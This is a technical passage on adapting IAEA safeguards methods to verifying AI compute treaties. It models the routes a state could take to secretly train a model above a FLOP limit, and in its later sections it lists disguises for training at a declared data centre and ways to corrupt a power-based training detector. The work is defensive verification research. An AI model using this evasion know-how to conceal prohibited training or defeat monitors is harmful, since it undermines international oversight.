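- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
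- the technical capabilities of its accounting system
- the agency's ability to use certain measures there, such as remote monitoring
- the state's cooperation with the agency
- the agency's experience of applying safeguards there

The IAEA says that these factors exclude politics and that it does not use them to grade states. The 2014 document adds that a team evaluates each state, a committee reviews the team's report, and the agency consults the state about how the agency uses the factors. It also says that the agency checks third-party information before acting on it and has found some of it not credible.

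This answer seems good for facilities, since a state without a reactor cannot misuse one. It is less convincing for cooperation and past experience, because inspectors have to judge how a state has behaved toward them, and people can disagree about that. Written procedures make these judgements easier to review but do not eliminate them.

Debate over the state-level concept continued after 2014. *The Future of IAEA Safeguards*, published by the American Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), lists the concept among the subjects of a dialogue between American and Russian experts, and in 2021 VCDNP still described it as a matter of debate. The IAEA went ahead with the concept anyway, and by 2016 had updated the 53 state-level approaches that existed in 2014, according to NTI.

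Since then the IAEA has tried to leave less to individual discretion. Its research plan (IAEA, 2018) listed among its top priorities the ability to use performance targets to work out how often and how intensively to inspect. *Developing a Tool for Acquisition Path Analysis and Strategy (TAPAS)* (2018), a paper for an IAEA symposium, argued that a standardised and reproducible analysis would help ensure equal treatment.

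*PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes the software the agency has since developed for this purpose. It gives the team responsible for a state a standard way to analyse the paths and apply the agency's goals for covering them. Each step's technical objective has a performance target that serves those goals, and the software calculates the minimum frequency and intensity of inspection needed to meet it.

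Only the targets for declared facilities are detection probabilities. According to *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, targets for undeclared activities are expected to specify how often staff carry out certain analyses and, where possible, field visits. Meeting such a target would show how much effort the agency had made, but not how likely it was to find a secret plant. For example, an analyst could study satellite images of a country every month and still have little chance of finding a small workshop.

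### Putting numbers on the paths

Listner, Canty, Stein, Rezniczek and Niemeyer also wanted the analysis to distinguish between states without discriminating against any. They published a procedure that an outsider can follow with pencil and paper.

Analysts treat the state's options as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each node is a form of nuclear material, such as natural uranium or spent fuel, and each edge is a process that turns one form into another. Two nodes can have several edges between them, because a state might be able to enrich uranium in either a declared plant or a secret one. If the state has no declared enrichment plant, the analyst deletes the edge for misusing one, but the edge for secret enrichment stays in every state's graph.

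Experts then grade each edge from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. The average of the three grades is the edge's weight, *w<sub>e</sub>*, and the length of a path is the sum of its weights:

*l<sub>i</sub>* = Σ *w<sub>e</sub>*, over all edges *e* on path *i*.

A shorter path is more attractive to a state. The software finds all the paths, because a state that expects inspectors on the shortest one may prefer the second shortest. Miller, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a prototype that also represents the fuel cycle as a graph.

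Averaging the grades can understate how much a difficult step limits a state. A step graded 3 for difficulty and 0 for time and cost has a weight of 1, the same as a step graded 1 on all three. But a state may be unable to take the more difficult step at all, even if it would be quick and cheap for someone who knew how.

The grades describe the technical task as if there were no inspectors. Listner and colleagues bring inspectors in through a game between two players. The state chooses either to comply or to follow one of the paths, and the inspectorate chooses which technical objectives to pursue. The most attractive path, with length *l*<sub>1</sub>, has a value of 1 to the state if it succeeds, and any other path has the value *d<sub>i</sub>* = *l*<sub>1</sub>/*l<sub>i</sub>*. If detection costs the state *b*, and *P*<sub>D</sub> is the probability of detection somewhere along the path,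 the state can expect

*d<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *P*<sub>D</sub>) − *b* *P*<sub>D</sub>.

A state that complies can expect −*f* *P*<sub>F</sub>, where *f* is the cost of a false alarm and *P*<sub>F</sub> its probability. Some rearranging shows that compliance is the better choice when

*P*<sub>D</sub> > (*d<sub>i</sub>* + *f* *P*<sub>F</sub>) / (*d<sub>i</sub>* + *b*).

When false alarms are negligible, inspectors need a better than 50% chance of detecting the most attractive path if getting caught is as bad for the state as success is good (*b* = 1). If getting caught is nine times as bad, they need just over 10%. False alarms raise the requirement because they make honesty less rewarding.

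The best path always has a value of 1, so the method compares paths within a state but not between states. The best path scores 1 both in a state with one easy path and in a state with only very hard ones. This protects the method from accusations that it ranks states, but also makes it less useful for deciding how to divide inspectors among them.

The full calculation looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only its own. The inspectorate can then search for the cheapest set of objectives that still leads the state to comply. All this requires a detection probability for every edge. Listner and colleagues say that models exist for declared facilities, but that nobody has solved the problem for secret facilities and undeclared imports. They offer four ways to start:

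- Assume that a full set of measures has the same 90% chance of detection as in declared facilities, and half the measures a 45% chance. Nobody could validate these figures.
- Use Bayes' theorem to combine pieces of evidence. This needs a prior probability that the state is cheating. Using the same prior for every state is unrealistic, and using different ones is discriminatory.
- Count past detections and failures. There are few cases, and the count is bound to leave out violations that nobody ever discovered.
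- Estimate the errors at each of five stages of intelligence work, from planning to passing on the result. If each stage had a 5% chance of missing the violation, the overall chance of missing it would be about 23%.

These make it harder to spend the whole budget on declared sites merely because success is easier to measure there, though none gives a figure that a verifier could rely on in a dispute.

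### Routes to a trained model

People have already tried to apply path analysis outside nuclear safeguards. Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, in *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification*, describe an exercise in November 2014 that tested whether it could work for arms control. The map below applies it to AI, for an invented state that has declared the 10,000-chip data centre from the earlier example. A treaty lets the state run existing models but prohibits training above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The state has four routes:

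```
declared site  --disguised training--------------------> trained model
declared site  --removing chips--> hidden site --training--> trained model
foreign seller --smuggling chips-> hidden site --training--> trained model
foreign cloud  --secret rental---> rented chips --training--> trained model
```

Each node before the trained model is a place where the state can obtain or use chips. The arrows are the steps the state takes, and the last step on each route is a training workload.

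The four kinds of step in a nuclear acquisition path don't map exactly onto AI computing. Diverting nuclear material and misusing a facility are separate acts, but an operator who runs disguised training does both at once, because the diverted computing capacity never leaves the site. Smuggling chips is clearly an undeclared import. Renting chips abroad is also a kind of import, but only data crosses the border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect.

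The next table grades each step as Listner and colleagues would. The grades are made up, but the times are calculated from the example site's speed. A time grade of 0 means less than a month, 1 means one to six months, 2 means six months to two years, and 3 means longer. Disguised training on a 10% share would take 289 days, as would training on 1,000 chips at a hidden site. Training on 5,000 rented chips would take 58 days.

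| Step | Difficulty, time, cost | Weight | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train at the declared site on a 10% share | 1, 2, 0 | 1.00 | Workload classifier; staff |
| Remove 1,000 declared chips | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | Chip counts; seals |
| Smuggle in 1,000 chips | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | Manufacturers' and export records |
| Equip a hidden site and train there | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | Satellite images; electricity use; staff; intelligence |
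| Rent 5,000 chips through a front company | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | Checks on the customer's identity |
| Train on the rented chips | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | The cloud provider; a classifier at the provider's site |

The first row departs slightly from the published method because training on a 10% share of the site already includes some concealment. A state that faced no inspections would use the whole site and finish in 29 days. A fuller map would have a separate edge for each share of the site.

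The length of each route is the sum of its weights. Suppose also that getting caught is as bad for the state as success is good, and that false alarms are negligible. The table then compares the detection probability the verifier needs with the one it has. The latter is based on assumed detection chances of 10% for each foreign-cloud step, 90% for a chip count, and 30% each for smuggling and the hidden site. Without a classifier, staff would expose disguised training 10% of the time.

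| Route | Length | Value to the state | Detection needed | Detection assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised training at the declared site | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 10% without a classifier, 90% with one |
| Foreign cloud | 1.33 | 0.75 | 43% | 19% |
| Chips removed to a hidden site | 3.00 | 0.33 | 25% | 93% |
| Smuggled chips at a hidden site | 4.00 | 0.25 | 20% | 51% |

Without a classifier, the state's best choice is disguised training at the declared site, with an expected payoff of 0.80. A classifier that raises detection there to 90% lowers that payoff to −0.80. The state then rents chips abroad instead of complying, with an expected payoff of about 0.42.

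A classifier that raised detection to 60% would have done just as well, since any detection rate above 50% makes disguised training worse for the state than compliance. The money for the extra 30 points would be better spent on checking cloud customers. Someone who looked only at test results would still see the better classifier as the obvious purchase.

The result changes little with the grades for the cloud route. If a second expert raised the cost grade of both cloud steps by one, the route's length would increase to 2.00 and the required detection probability would fall to 33%, still well above 19%. The severity of the punishment matters much more. If getting caught were nine times as bad as success is good, the verifier would need a detection probability of no more than about 10% on any route. The cloud checks would then already be enough, as would a mediocre classifier at the declared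 site.

Multiplying the chances of escaping detection at each step also assumes that the steps are independent. One employee who knows about both the smuggling and the hidden site could expose both. An intelligence service with no sources in the country would probably miss both, and the true chance of detection would then be below 51%.

### What a classifier can observe

A classifier at the declared site directly observes only one of the six steps, disguised training. It might register a drop in activity if the operator removed a thousand chips, but counting the chips is a simpler and clearer check. It cannot observe hidden sites, so to detect those the verifier depends on supply-chain controls like those Shavit proposes, or on whistleblowers and intelligence.

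The foreign cloud is a less clear-cut case. If the host country has joined the agreement and the cloud provider has installed sensors, a classifier there could detect that somebody was training a large model, but it could not identify the customer or link several smaller rentals to the same state, so the provider would have to know its customers. If the host country has not joined, the verifier may have no sensors there. An agreement could restrict dealings with such countries, but a classifier would not help enforce those restrictions.

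Two measures can also both miss a combined route. For example, the operator could install smuggled chips in the declared data centre. Sensors attached to individual declared chips would miss them, while a sensor on the building's power supply would include their power use in the total. Testing a classifier on recordings from declared chips would not reveal this gap, because it results from where the sensors are placed.

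The routes also differ in how much warning they give. Smuggling chips and equipping a hidden site could take two years or more, all of which gives the verifier time to notice before training starts. Renting gives much less warning. If the state uses 5,000 chips and a response takes 14 days, an alarm must come by about day 44 of the run to be useful. A classifier that forces a state from the declared site to a hidden one is therefore useful even if the state persists, because the new route is slower and has more steps to detect. This advantage shrinks once the hidden site exists, since the state can train a second model there without smuggling anything more.

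The dispute over equal treatment would also arise under an AI agreement. A country with chip factories could divert new chips before anyone registered them, and a country with a large cloud industry could hide a run among more customers. Inspecting both countries the same way would leave some of these routes unwatched, but each would have to accept the other's map of routes if inspections differed. Rivals could make this easier by agreeing on the list of steps and the grading rules before applying them to any country.

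Path analysis gives the classifier a fairly narrow objective. For the 10% share in the example, the classifier has to detect undeclared training at the declared site by day 275, when the operator has completed about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The objective does not specify how the operator might disguise the work. The IAEA uses a separate procedure, diversion path analysis, to list the ways of removing material from a single facility and concealing the removal.

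## Listing the ways to cheat inside a declared site

Diversion path analysis covers one facility at a time. The analyst asks what a cheater could remove from the building, from where, how fast, and how they could hide the loss. The analyst then checks which inspection measures would reveal each combination. The IAEA definition also covers misuse of a facility, which is the part that matters for a data centre. Formally, the agency uses the term for states whose agreements cover only particular items or facilities, but the same questions come up wherever inspectors plan for a single site.

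### Taking a plant apart

Murphey and Schleter's *Practicality of Diversion Path Analysis* describes and tests a procedure from the US National Bureau of Standards. The analyst sets the bounds of the study and divides the plant into unit processes, such as dissolving, mixing or filling containers. After examining each process in detail, the analyst writes down what would make each of a set of generalised diversion paths possible there. This is tedious, but it makes it harder to skip a combination of process and path just because it seems unlikely.

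American agencies also used the method against theft by a knowledgeable employee, who has to deceive the employer. In international safeguards, the thief may be the employer, who keeps the books, calibrates the scales and decides when material moves, so the list of ways to hide a loss is longer.

*Systems Analysis of Safeguards Effectiveness in a Uranium Conversion Facility*, work by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy, builds its diversion scenarios from directed graphs and fault trees. A fault tree starts with the event that inspectors want to prevent and works backwards through the combinations that could cause it. A conversion plant makes uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use, and ships it in large steel cylinders. A much simplified tree for such a plant (not Livermore's own) could look like this:

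```
10 tonnes of natural uranium leave the plant without detection
|
+-- AND someone removes the uranium
|      +-- OR  whole cylinders, all at once
|      +-- OR  small amounts from many cylinders, over months
|
+-- AND inspectors find nothing wrong
       +-- OR  dummy or borrowed cylinders fill the gaps
       +-- OR  records overstate shipments or waste
       +-- OR  the loss stays within measurement error
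```

Ten tonnes is one significant quantity of natural uranium. Both branches under the AND gate have to succeed, so inspectors can concentrate on whichever is easier to block. The Livermore analysis also assigns probabilities to its safeguards indicators, which lets analysts compare scenarios.

The lower branch follows the concealment methods in the IAEA's glossary, which also lists tampering with cameras or seals and obstructing inspectors. According to the glossary, concealment may start before any material leaves and continue for a long time. An inspector who checks only when material is removed could miss the earlier concealment.

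A plant's design partly determines how hard it is to monitor. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) points to research reactors that can change fuel quickly while running and those whose cores have room for many fuel assemblies or targets. An operator could insert undeclared targets into either kind with a low chance of detection. The computing counterpart is probably a site that moves chips between tasks every few minutes. The operator of a site that serves one model on a fixed set of chips has fewer changes to explain.

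PNNL (2017) warns that comparing a plant that uses a new process with older designs may not be enough, and that the designer may need a full path assessment. A data centre with a new kind of chip or a new way of training would need the same.

### How fast, and how much from each item

The IAEA calls a diversion abrupt if a state takes a significant quantity in a single action. A smaller amount can also count as abrupt if it makes up a large fraction of the declared stock. A protracted diversion is a series of small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over one material balance period, the time between two stocktakings. Inspectors can detect an abrupt diversion by checking the stock between stocktakings. They usually rely on the material balance to detect a protracted one.

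Inspectors also classify what is wrong with a single item, such as one cylinder. A gross defect means that all or most of the declared material is missing. In a partial defect a substantial fraction is missing, and in a bias defect only a small fraction. A common type of transport cylinder holds about 12.5 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 8.5 tonnes of uranium, so a state could collect its ten tonnes in very different ways:

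| Defect | Missing from each cylinder (example) | Cylinders affected | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | Everything | 2 | A quick test for the presence of uranium |
| Partial | Half | 3 | A measurement of moderate accuracy |
| Bias | 1% | About 120 | Accurate weighing and laboratory analysis |

In the hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips, an operator could divert 10% of the computing capacity to training by using 1,000 chips full time, 2,000 chips half the time, or all 10,000 chips a tenth of the time. Each arrangement reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 289 days.

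These arrangements call for different tests. If a tenth of the chips do nothing but train and the verifier puts sensors on 100 chips chosen at random, about ten of the sensors should be on training chips, which a crude classifier could identify. If the operator spreads the training over every chip, all 100 sensors record a little of it, and a classifier that can recognise a 10% share helps more than extra sensors. A developer who tests only on recordings of pure training has tested only for gross defects and doesn't know whether the classifier would detect training spread across every chip.

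### Six routes through an inference site

The catalogue below is for a site whose operator has declared only inference. It sorts disguises by what the operator does, and each class covers many specific methods.

| Route | Prohibited computation per day | Cost to the operator | Signals that might remain | What could help besides a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training job labelled as inference | Up to 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Lost customers | All the usual signs of training | Repeating declared jobs; compute accounting |
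| Training mixed with real inference | 3.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> at a 10% share, 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> at half | Slower service | Short bursts of training; little spare capacity | Customer records; compute accounting |
| Work split among machines or sites | Up to 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> per site | Slow exchange between groups | Training in each group; regular traffic between groups | Limits on bandwidth; comparing sites |
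| Permitted inference that supplies training | Up to 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> if the treaty counts it | Very little | Frequent new weights; outputs that no customer requested | Receipts for inference; network taps |
| Training reshaped to resemble inference | 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> if throughput halves | Lower throughput or slower learning | Brief optimizer updates; an odd rhythm | A second kind of sensor; compute accounting |
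| Interference with sensors or records | Up to 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Equipment; risk of exposure | Gaps, broken seals, readings that disagree | Witnessed recordings; control runs |

Several rows rely on compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that a developer would prove, without revealing the contents of its workloads, that none of them contributed to a prohibited run and that their operations add up to the data centre's total capacity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that the chips could supply signed measurements of their activity for this purpose.

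A verifier can check the records by repeating declared jobs. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a data centre, trusted by both sides, that would re-run part of the declared work to confirm that it took place. If a group of chips is recorded as having spent Tuesday answering questions with a declared model, the trusted site can repeat some of the questions and compare the answers. This would expose a training job with an entirely false label. However, matching answers don't show how long the work took. If every declared job needed only 90% of its recorded capacity, the remaining 10% would be enough for the 289-day run, so the verifier also has to check how much capacity the jobs needed.

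**Mixing.** Kimpson recorded two ways of mixing training with real inference. In time-sharing, training and inference alternate in slots. In co-location, they run at the same time as separate processes, and training uses the capacity that inference leaves spare. Kimpson tried co-location with training shares of 25%, 50% and 75%. At the example site, training at these shares would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 116, 58 and 39 days, if a share of the running time gives the same share of the computation.

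An operator with little customer demand at night may lose almost no money by mixing training with real inference. Gargiulo and Kulp mixed training with decoy inference, which no customer had requested, and lost about half the training throughput. The same slowdown would cost an operator less if the inference were real, because customers would pay for it. A verifier who assumed that all mixing costs as much as using decoys would probably rank this route too low.

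**Splitting** a run among several groups of chips hides the run's size but leaves signs of training in each group, so it is most useful to a cheater where an agreement permits small training jobs. Kimpson and colleagues point out that their power detector would also respond to permitted fine-tuning, and that determining a run's size requires other measurements.

The groups do have to exchange what they have learned, so Scher and Thiergart would divide the site into small pods of chips with slow connections to the outside. For the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, sending the gradients once over a ten-gigabit connection would take about 27 minutes, as long as copying the weights. A training step in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues takes about a second, so ordinary training across pods would be far too slow. Training methods that exchange updates less often weaken this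 protection, so the bandwidth limit has to account for the best such method.

**Supplying.** A power classifier is least useful when the prohibited activity is real inference. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, generating attempts took 55 seconds of every minute and the gradient work took five. If the operator put these on separate chips of equal speed, 10,000 chips generating attempts would need about 900 others for the gradients, and those 900 could be at a hidden site. A hidden site of 1,000 chips needed 289 days to reach the goal on its own. With the declared site generating attempts for it, the two could reach the same total in as little as a month, though in practice it would take longer because memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can generate text.

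If the treaty counts generation, the verifier needs to know which model produced the outputs and where they went. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* separates workload classification, which identifies the kind of work, from detailed workload verification, which establishes properties of the model or its data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests using inference receipts to confirm which model a company has deployed, which is a form of detailed workload verification. A series of receipts from slightly different models would be a reason to ask questions.

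**Interfering.** An operator can attack the measurement without changing the workload. Kimpson's detector sets its alarm threshold from 340 five-second windows (about 28 minutes) of declared work, recorded on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to these, the detector no longer flagged any of the co-located training that most resembled inference. It also raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no sign of a problem.

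The usual way to test a detector is a control run, in which the verifier has the chips do known training and checks whether the detector flags it. Here an ordinary control run would have been falsely reassuring, because the corrupted detector still flagged over 99% of undisguised training. Kimpson recommends controls that resemble the hidden work as closely as possible, and recordings made while the operator cannot train.

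Energy storage is a harder case because it may be legitimate. A large battery between the chips and the power meter could smooth the rhythm of training without slowing the run, and grid operators may want such smoothing. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this, but they suggest placing a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, since its charging would follow the same rhythm. If the battery is inside the racks, the verifier's meter has to be there too.

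The IAEA treats evidence of tampering with its equipment as a possible anomaly even if no material is missing. It does the same when it cannot meet a safeguards objective, "regardless of the reason". A similar rule for data centres would make interference riskier, since the operator could not expect a sensor failure to go uninvestigated.

### What a disguise costs

A disguise that wastes a fraction *p* of the training throughput lengthens the run. With *G* as the goal quantity, *C* as the site's daily training capacity and *s* as the diverted share, the run takes

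*T* = *G* / (*sC*(1 − *p*)) days.

In the running example, a disguise that halves throughput lengthens the 29-day run at full use to 58 days and the 289-day run at a 10% share to 579 days.

Researchers have measured losses of about this size. The right-hand column applies their results to the example site.

| Disguise | Measured cost | Days to match an undisguised 29-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimizer update (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 28–56% lower throughput | 40–65 |
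| Slowing the work down (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 39–42% lower throughput | 48–50 |
| Adding decoy inference (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 48–56% lower throughput | 56–66 |
| Training a small add-on among decoy inference (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 34–69% lower throughput | 44–94 |
| Idle time of random length (Kimpson and colleagues) | 159% more time, at the most effective setting | 75 |
| Varying the work in each step (Kimpson and colleagues) | 93–267% more computation | 56–106 |

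These figures are weak evidence about large training runs, because Gargiulo and Kulp measured fine-tuning on one chip and reported throughput for only four models. Breaking up the optimizer update reduced throughput by 56% on the smallest model and 28% on the largest. If the loss kept shrinking as models grew, this disguise could slow the training of a frontier model only slightly. But the largest of the four also had a different architecture, so size may not explain its smaller loss. The table also doesn't show that the small add-on can change only a limited part of what the model does.

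Varying the work in each step is a different sort of disguise, because the chips stay busy and process as much data as before. The loss is in learning. Kimpson and colleagues use a standard model in which a step on a batch of *B* examples achieves a fraction

*h*(*B*) = *B* / (*B* + *B*<sub>noise</sub>)

of the most that one step could achieve. The progress per example is therefore proportional to 1/(*B* + *B*<sub>noise</sub>), which falls as the batch grows. They count batches in micro-batches, small groups of examples that the chip processes together, and measured *B*<sub>noise</sub> at about 14. With ordinary batches of eight, the progress per example is proportional to 1/22. With a batch of 64 it is proportional to 1/78, or 28% as much. The disguise includes some very large batches, and much of the data in them is wasted.

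The model predicted that one form of this disguise would need 163% more computation, but in a training run it needed 267% more. Another form, which hid training better, needed 93% more, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the settings separately for the disguised and undisguised runs. The trained model had only 30 million parameters, so nobody knows whether the percentages would be similar for a large one.

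If the treaty limit is a number of operations, a disguise that lowers throughput gives the verifier more time before the operator crosses it, but one that only slows learning does not. An operator who loses half the throughput needs 58 days instead of 29 to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training. An operator whose disguised training needs 93% more computation for the same result still reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on day 29, but with a model that undisguised training could have produced with about 5.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

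At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, doubling the length of the 29-day run costs about $14 million, which would hardly stop a government. Doubling the 289-day run on a tenth of the chips costs the same. The added time matters more than the money, because it gives the verifier longer to catch the run. If a response takes 14 days, doubling the run from 29 to 58 days moves the last useful day for an alarm from day 15 to day 44.

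If a classifier has a 10% chance of detecting undisguised training on any one day and the days are independent, its chance of raising a useful alarm over 15 days is 1 − 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or about 79%. A disguise that halves both the throughput and the daily chance of detection raises the chance of a useful alarm to 1 − 0.95<sup>44</sup>, or about 90%, because the classifier has 44 days to detect the slower training. At that throughput, the disguise helps the operator only if it cuts the daily chance of detection below about 3.5%.

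Detection results from different days may not be independent, though. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 runs that used their most effective disguise, and 25 of them would have gone undetected however long the monitoring lasted, because the detector's scores on those runs were too close to its scores on inference. Tests therefore have to cover whole runs, since a detection rate for short windows can't show whether the misses all come from the same few runs.

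### When another route becomes more attractive

A verifier can rank a disguise lower if its cost would push the operator towards another route. For example, in the previous section's invented grades, disguised training on a 10% share scored 1 for difficulty, 2 for time and 0 for cost, for a length of 1.00. Renting chips abroad was less attractive, with a length of 1.33.

Halving the throughput does not change the ranking, because the run then takes 579 days, which is still between six months and two years, so its time grade stays at 2. If the disguise wastes three-quarters of the throughput, the run takes 1,157 days and its time grade rises to 3. This makes the path length 1.33, the same as for renting from a foreign cloud. If the lost capacity also raises the cost grade from 0 to 1, the length becomes 1.67 and renting is the better choice.

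Falling compute requirements are another reason to doubt that anyone would choose a run of 1,157 days, or about 38 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today would take about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> by the end of the run. An operator could wait two or three years, train an equivalent model much more quickly, and spend far less time at risk of detection.

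These rankings depend on the cheater's alternatives. If the countries that rent out chips joined the agreement and checked their customers, a slow disguise at home might become the best option left. The verifier should therefore record each disguise it sets aside and why, and reconsider it when another route closes.

### From the catalogue to test cases

The verifier turns the catalogue into a set of tests by combining each of the six routes with two tempos and three levels of efficiency loss, which gives 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 cells. In the example, the tempos are full use of the site and use of a 10% share. The losses are none, half and three-quarters of the throughput, and the highest is slightly greater than any in the table of measured efficiency losses. Each column heading gives the number of days the run takes to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

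| Route | Full use, no loss (29) | Full use, half lost (58) | Full use, three-quarters lost (116) | 10% share, no loss (289) | 10% share, half lost (579) | 10% share, three-quarters lost (1,157) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole job mislabelled | Test | – | – | Test | – | – |
| Mixed with real inference | – | – | – | Test | Test | – |
| Split among machines or sites | Test | Test | Test | Test | Test | – |
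| Inference that supplies training | Test | – | – | Test | – | – |
| Reshaped to resemble inference | Test | Test | Test | Test | Test | – |
| Interference with sensors or records | Test | – | – | Test | – | – |

Half of the cells can be ruled out, twelve of them because they combine an efficiency loss with a route that doesn't need one. A falsely labeled job runs at full speed, and if the operator slows the job down to hide it, it belongs in the row for reshaped activity. Inference that supplies training is real inference, so it needs no distortion. An operator who has blinded the sensors has no reason to disguise the work as well.

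Three more cells are impossible because at full use there are no customers whose inference could be mixed with the training. Mixing is possible at a 50% share and takes 58 days at the example site, so a careful tester would add it as a case for this route. The last three cells are the 1,157-day runs, which rank below other routes under the cost argument.

The cells for reshaping a workload without any loss stay in the list, although every disguise in the table of measurements causes some loss. An operator would prefer a lossless disguise to any other, and the lack of a published example is weak evidence that nobody will find one. The tester can leave these cells empty and ask an independent team to look for disguises that belong in them.

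Each remaining cell sets what the tester should record and the deadline for an alarm. For training reshaped at full use with half the throughput lost, the recordings should contain about 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training a day, and an alarm is timely if it comes by day 44. The cell does not specify a disguise, so the tester should use several that fit it and keep some secret from the developer.

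The cells for inference that supplies training need a different pass mark. A power classifier retrained to flag this activity would probably flag customers' work too, so the tester has to run the classifier with the network taps and inference receipts and score them as one system.

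## Setting detection probabilities and the inspection effort they require

The test cells don't specify how often the classifier has to succeed. A verifier would have to check everything with a perfect instrument to succeed every time. The IAEA instead chooses a detection probability below 100% and calculates how many items its inspectors must check to reach it.

### Low, medium and high

The agency's planners have traditionally used three levels: 20% (low), 50% (medium) and 90% (high). Broadly, the high level was for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and for spent fuel going into storage casks that inspectors can't easily reopen. The medium level was for less sensitive material such as low-enriched uranium. The low level was mostly for rechecking items already under seals or cameras.

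These levels date from the era of the Safeguards Criteria. The IAEA now sets a performance target for each technical objective, but it describes its state-level approaches and annual inspection plans as internal documents, so outsiders cannot look up the percentage it applies to a particular plant. An example in its 2022 glossary gives inspectors a 50% chance of detecting gross defects in fresh fuel, but it does not refer to any real facility. One argument for this secrecy is that a state that knew the targets were 90% at one of its plants and 20% at another would know to divert material from the second.

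The three levels are conventions that nobody seems to have derived from evidence about what deters states. *Detection probabilities in fuel cycle oriented safeguards* treats the significant quantities and deadlines as settled but notes that detection probabilities are still open to some interpretation. The agency's glossary calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". In the game between state and inspectorate described earlier, the probability needed for deterrence ranged from about 10% to 50%, depending on how much the state feared getting caught. A 90% target is well above that range, which leaves a margin if planners have misjudged the state or their own instruments.

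### How many items to check

Inspectors sort material into strata, which are groups of similar items, and draw up a sampling plan for each. According to *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, the usual formula simplifies by assuming that all items in a stratum have the same mass and that a cheater takes the same amount from each item he tampers with.

Suppose a stratum has *N* items, and a cheater must falsify *d* of them to hide the loss of the goal quantity. Inspectors choose *n* items at random and, for now, recognise any falsified item they check. A particular falsified item escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. If it does, the *n* chosen items are all among the other *N* − 1, so the next falsified item escapes with probability 1 − *n*/(*N* − 1). The chance that all *d* escape is therefore

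(1 − *n*/*N*) × (1 − *n*/(*N* − 1)) × … × (1 − *n*/(*N* − *d* + 1)).

When *d* is much smaller than *N*, these factors are nearly equal, and their product is close to (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*d*</sup>. If *b* is the chance of missing the diversion that the verifier will tolerate, setting the two equal gives

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*<sup>1/*d*</sup>).

If a store has 200 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, a cheater who empties containers has to empty four to get the significant quantity of 8 kg.

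| Level | Tolerated miss, *b* | Containers to check | Detection from the exact product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 11 | 20.4% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 32 | 50.5% |
| High | 0.1 | 88 | 90.4% |

The approximation slightly overestimates the number of checks needed, since checking 87 containers would give a 90% detection probability. Going from medium to high takes 56 more checks, compared with the 32 needed to reach medium.

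An inspection sample has to grow with the stock, unlike an opinion poll, which needs hardly more respondents in a large country than in a small one. With 2,000 containers, the cheater still needs only four, and inspectors have to check about 876 to reach the high level. The size of the containers matters much less. If the original 400 kg were in 4,000 containers of 100 g, the cheater would have to empty 80 of them, and 114 checks would be enough. When *d* is large, *n* is close to the number of goal quantities in the stock (here 50) multiplied by ln(1/*b*), which is 2.3 at the high level.

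### When the instrument can miss

A cheater might take only part of a container's contents, and *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agency allows for this. Inspectors detect a diversion only if they select a falsified item and their instrument identifies it as falsified. Under the agency's procedure, an item with overstated contents counts as identified if its measured value is more than three standard deviations below the declared value.

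The next table applies this rule to the 200 plutonium containers for three instruments, with assumed standard deviations of 15%, 5% and 0.5%. Each percentage is the chance that inspectors will identify a falsified container if they have selected it.

| Missing from each falsified container | Containers falsified | Quick instrument (15%) | Moderate (5%) | Precise (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
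| Half | 8 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| A tenth | 40 | 0.5% | 13% | 100% |
| A fiftieth | 200 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 85% |

If the instrument identifies a selected item with probability *q*, the sampling formula becomes roughly

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*<sup>1/*d*</sup>)/*q*.

If four containers were falsified and *q* were 50%, inspectors would have to measure about 175 of the 200 to reach the high level. If *q* were below about 44%, they could not reach it even by measuring every container once.

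Precise measurements are slow and expensive, so inspectors combine methods. In this example, they could measure 56 containers with the quick instrument, 20 with the moderate one and 12 with the precise one, still 88 containers in total. That gives at least a 90% chance of detection in every row. A few precise measurements are enough to detect theft of a little material from each of many containers, because even a small sample will almost certainly include a falsified container.

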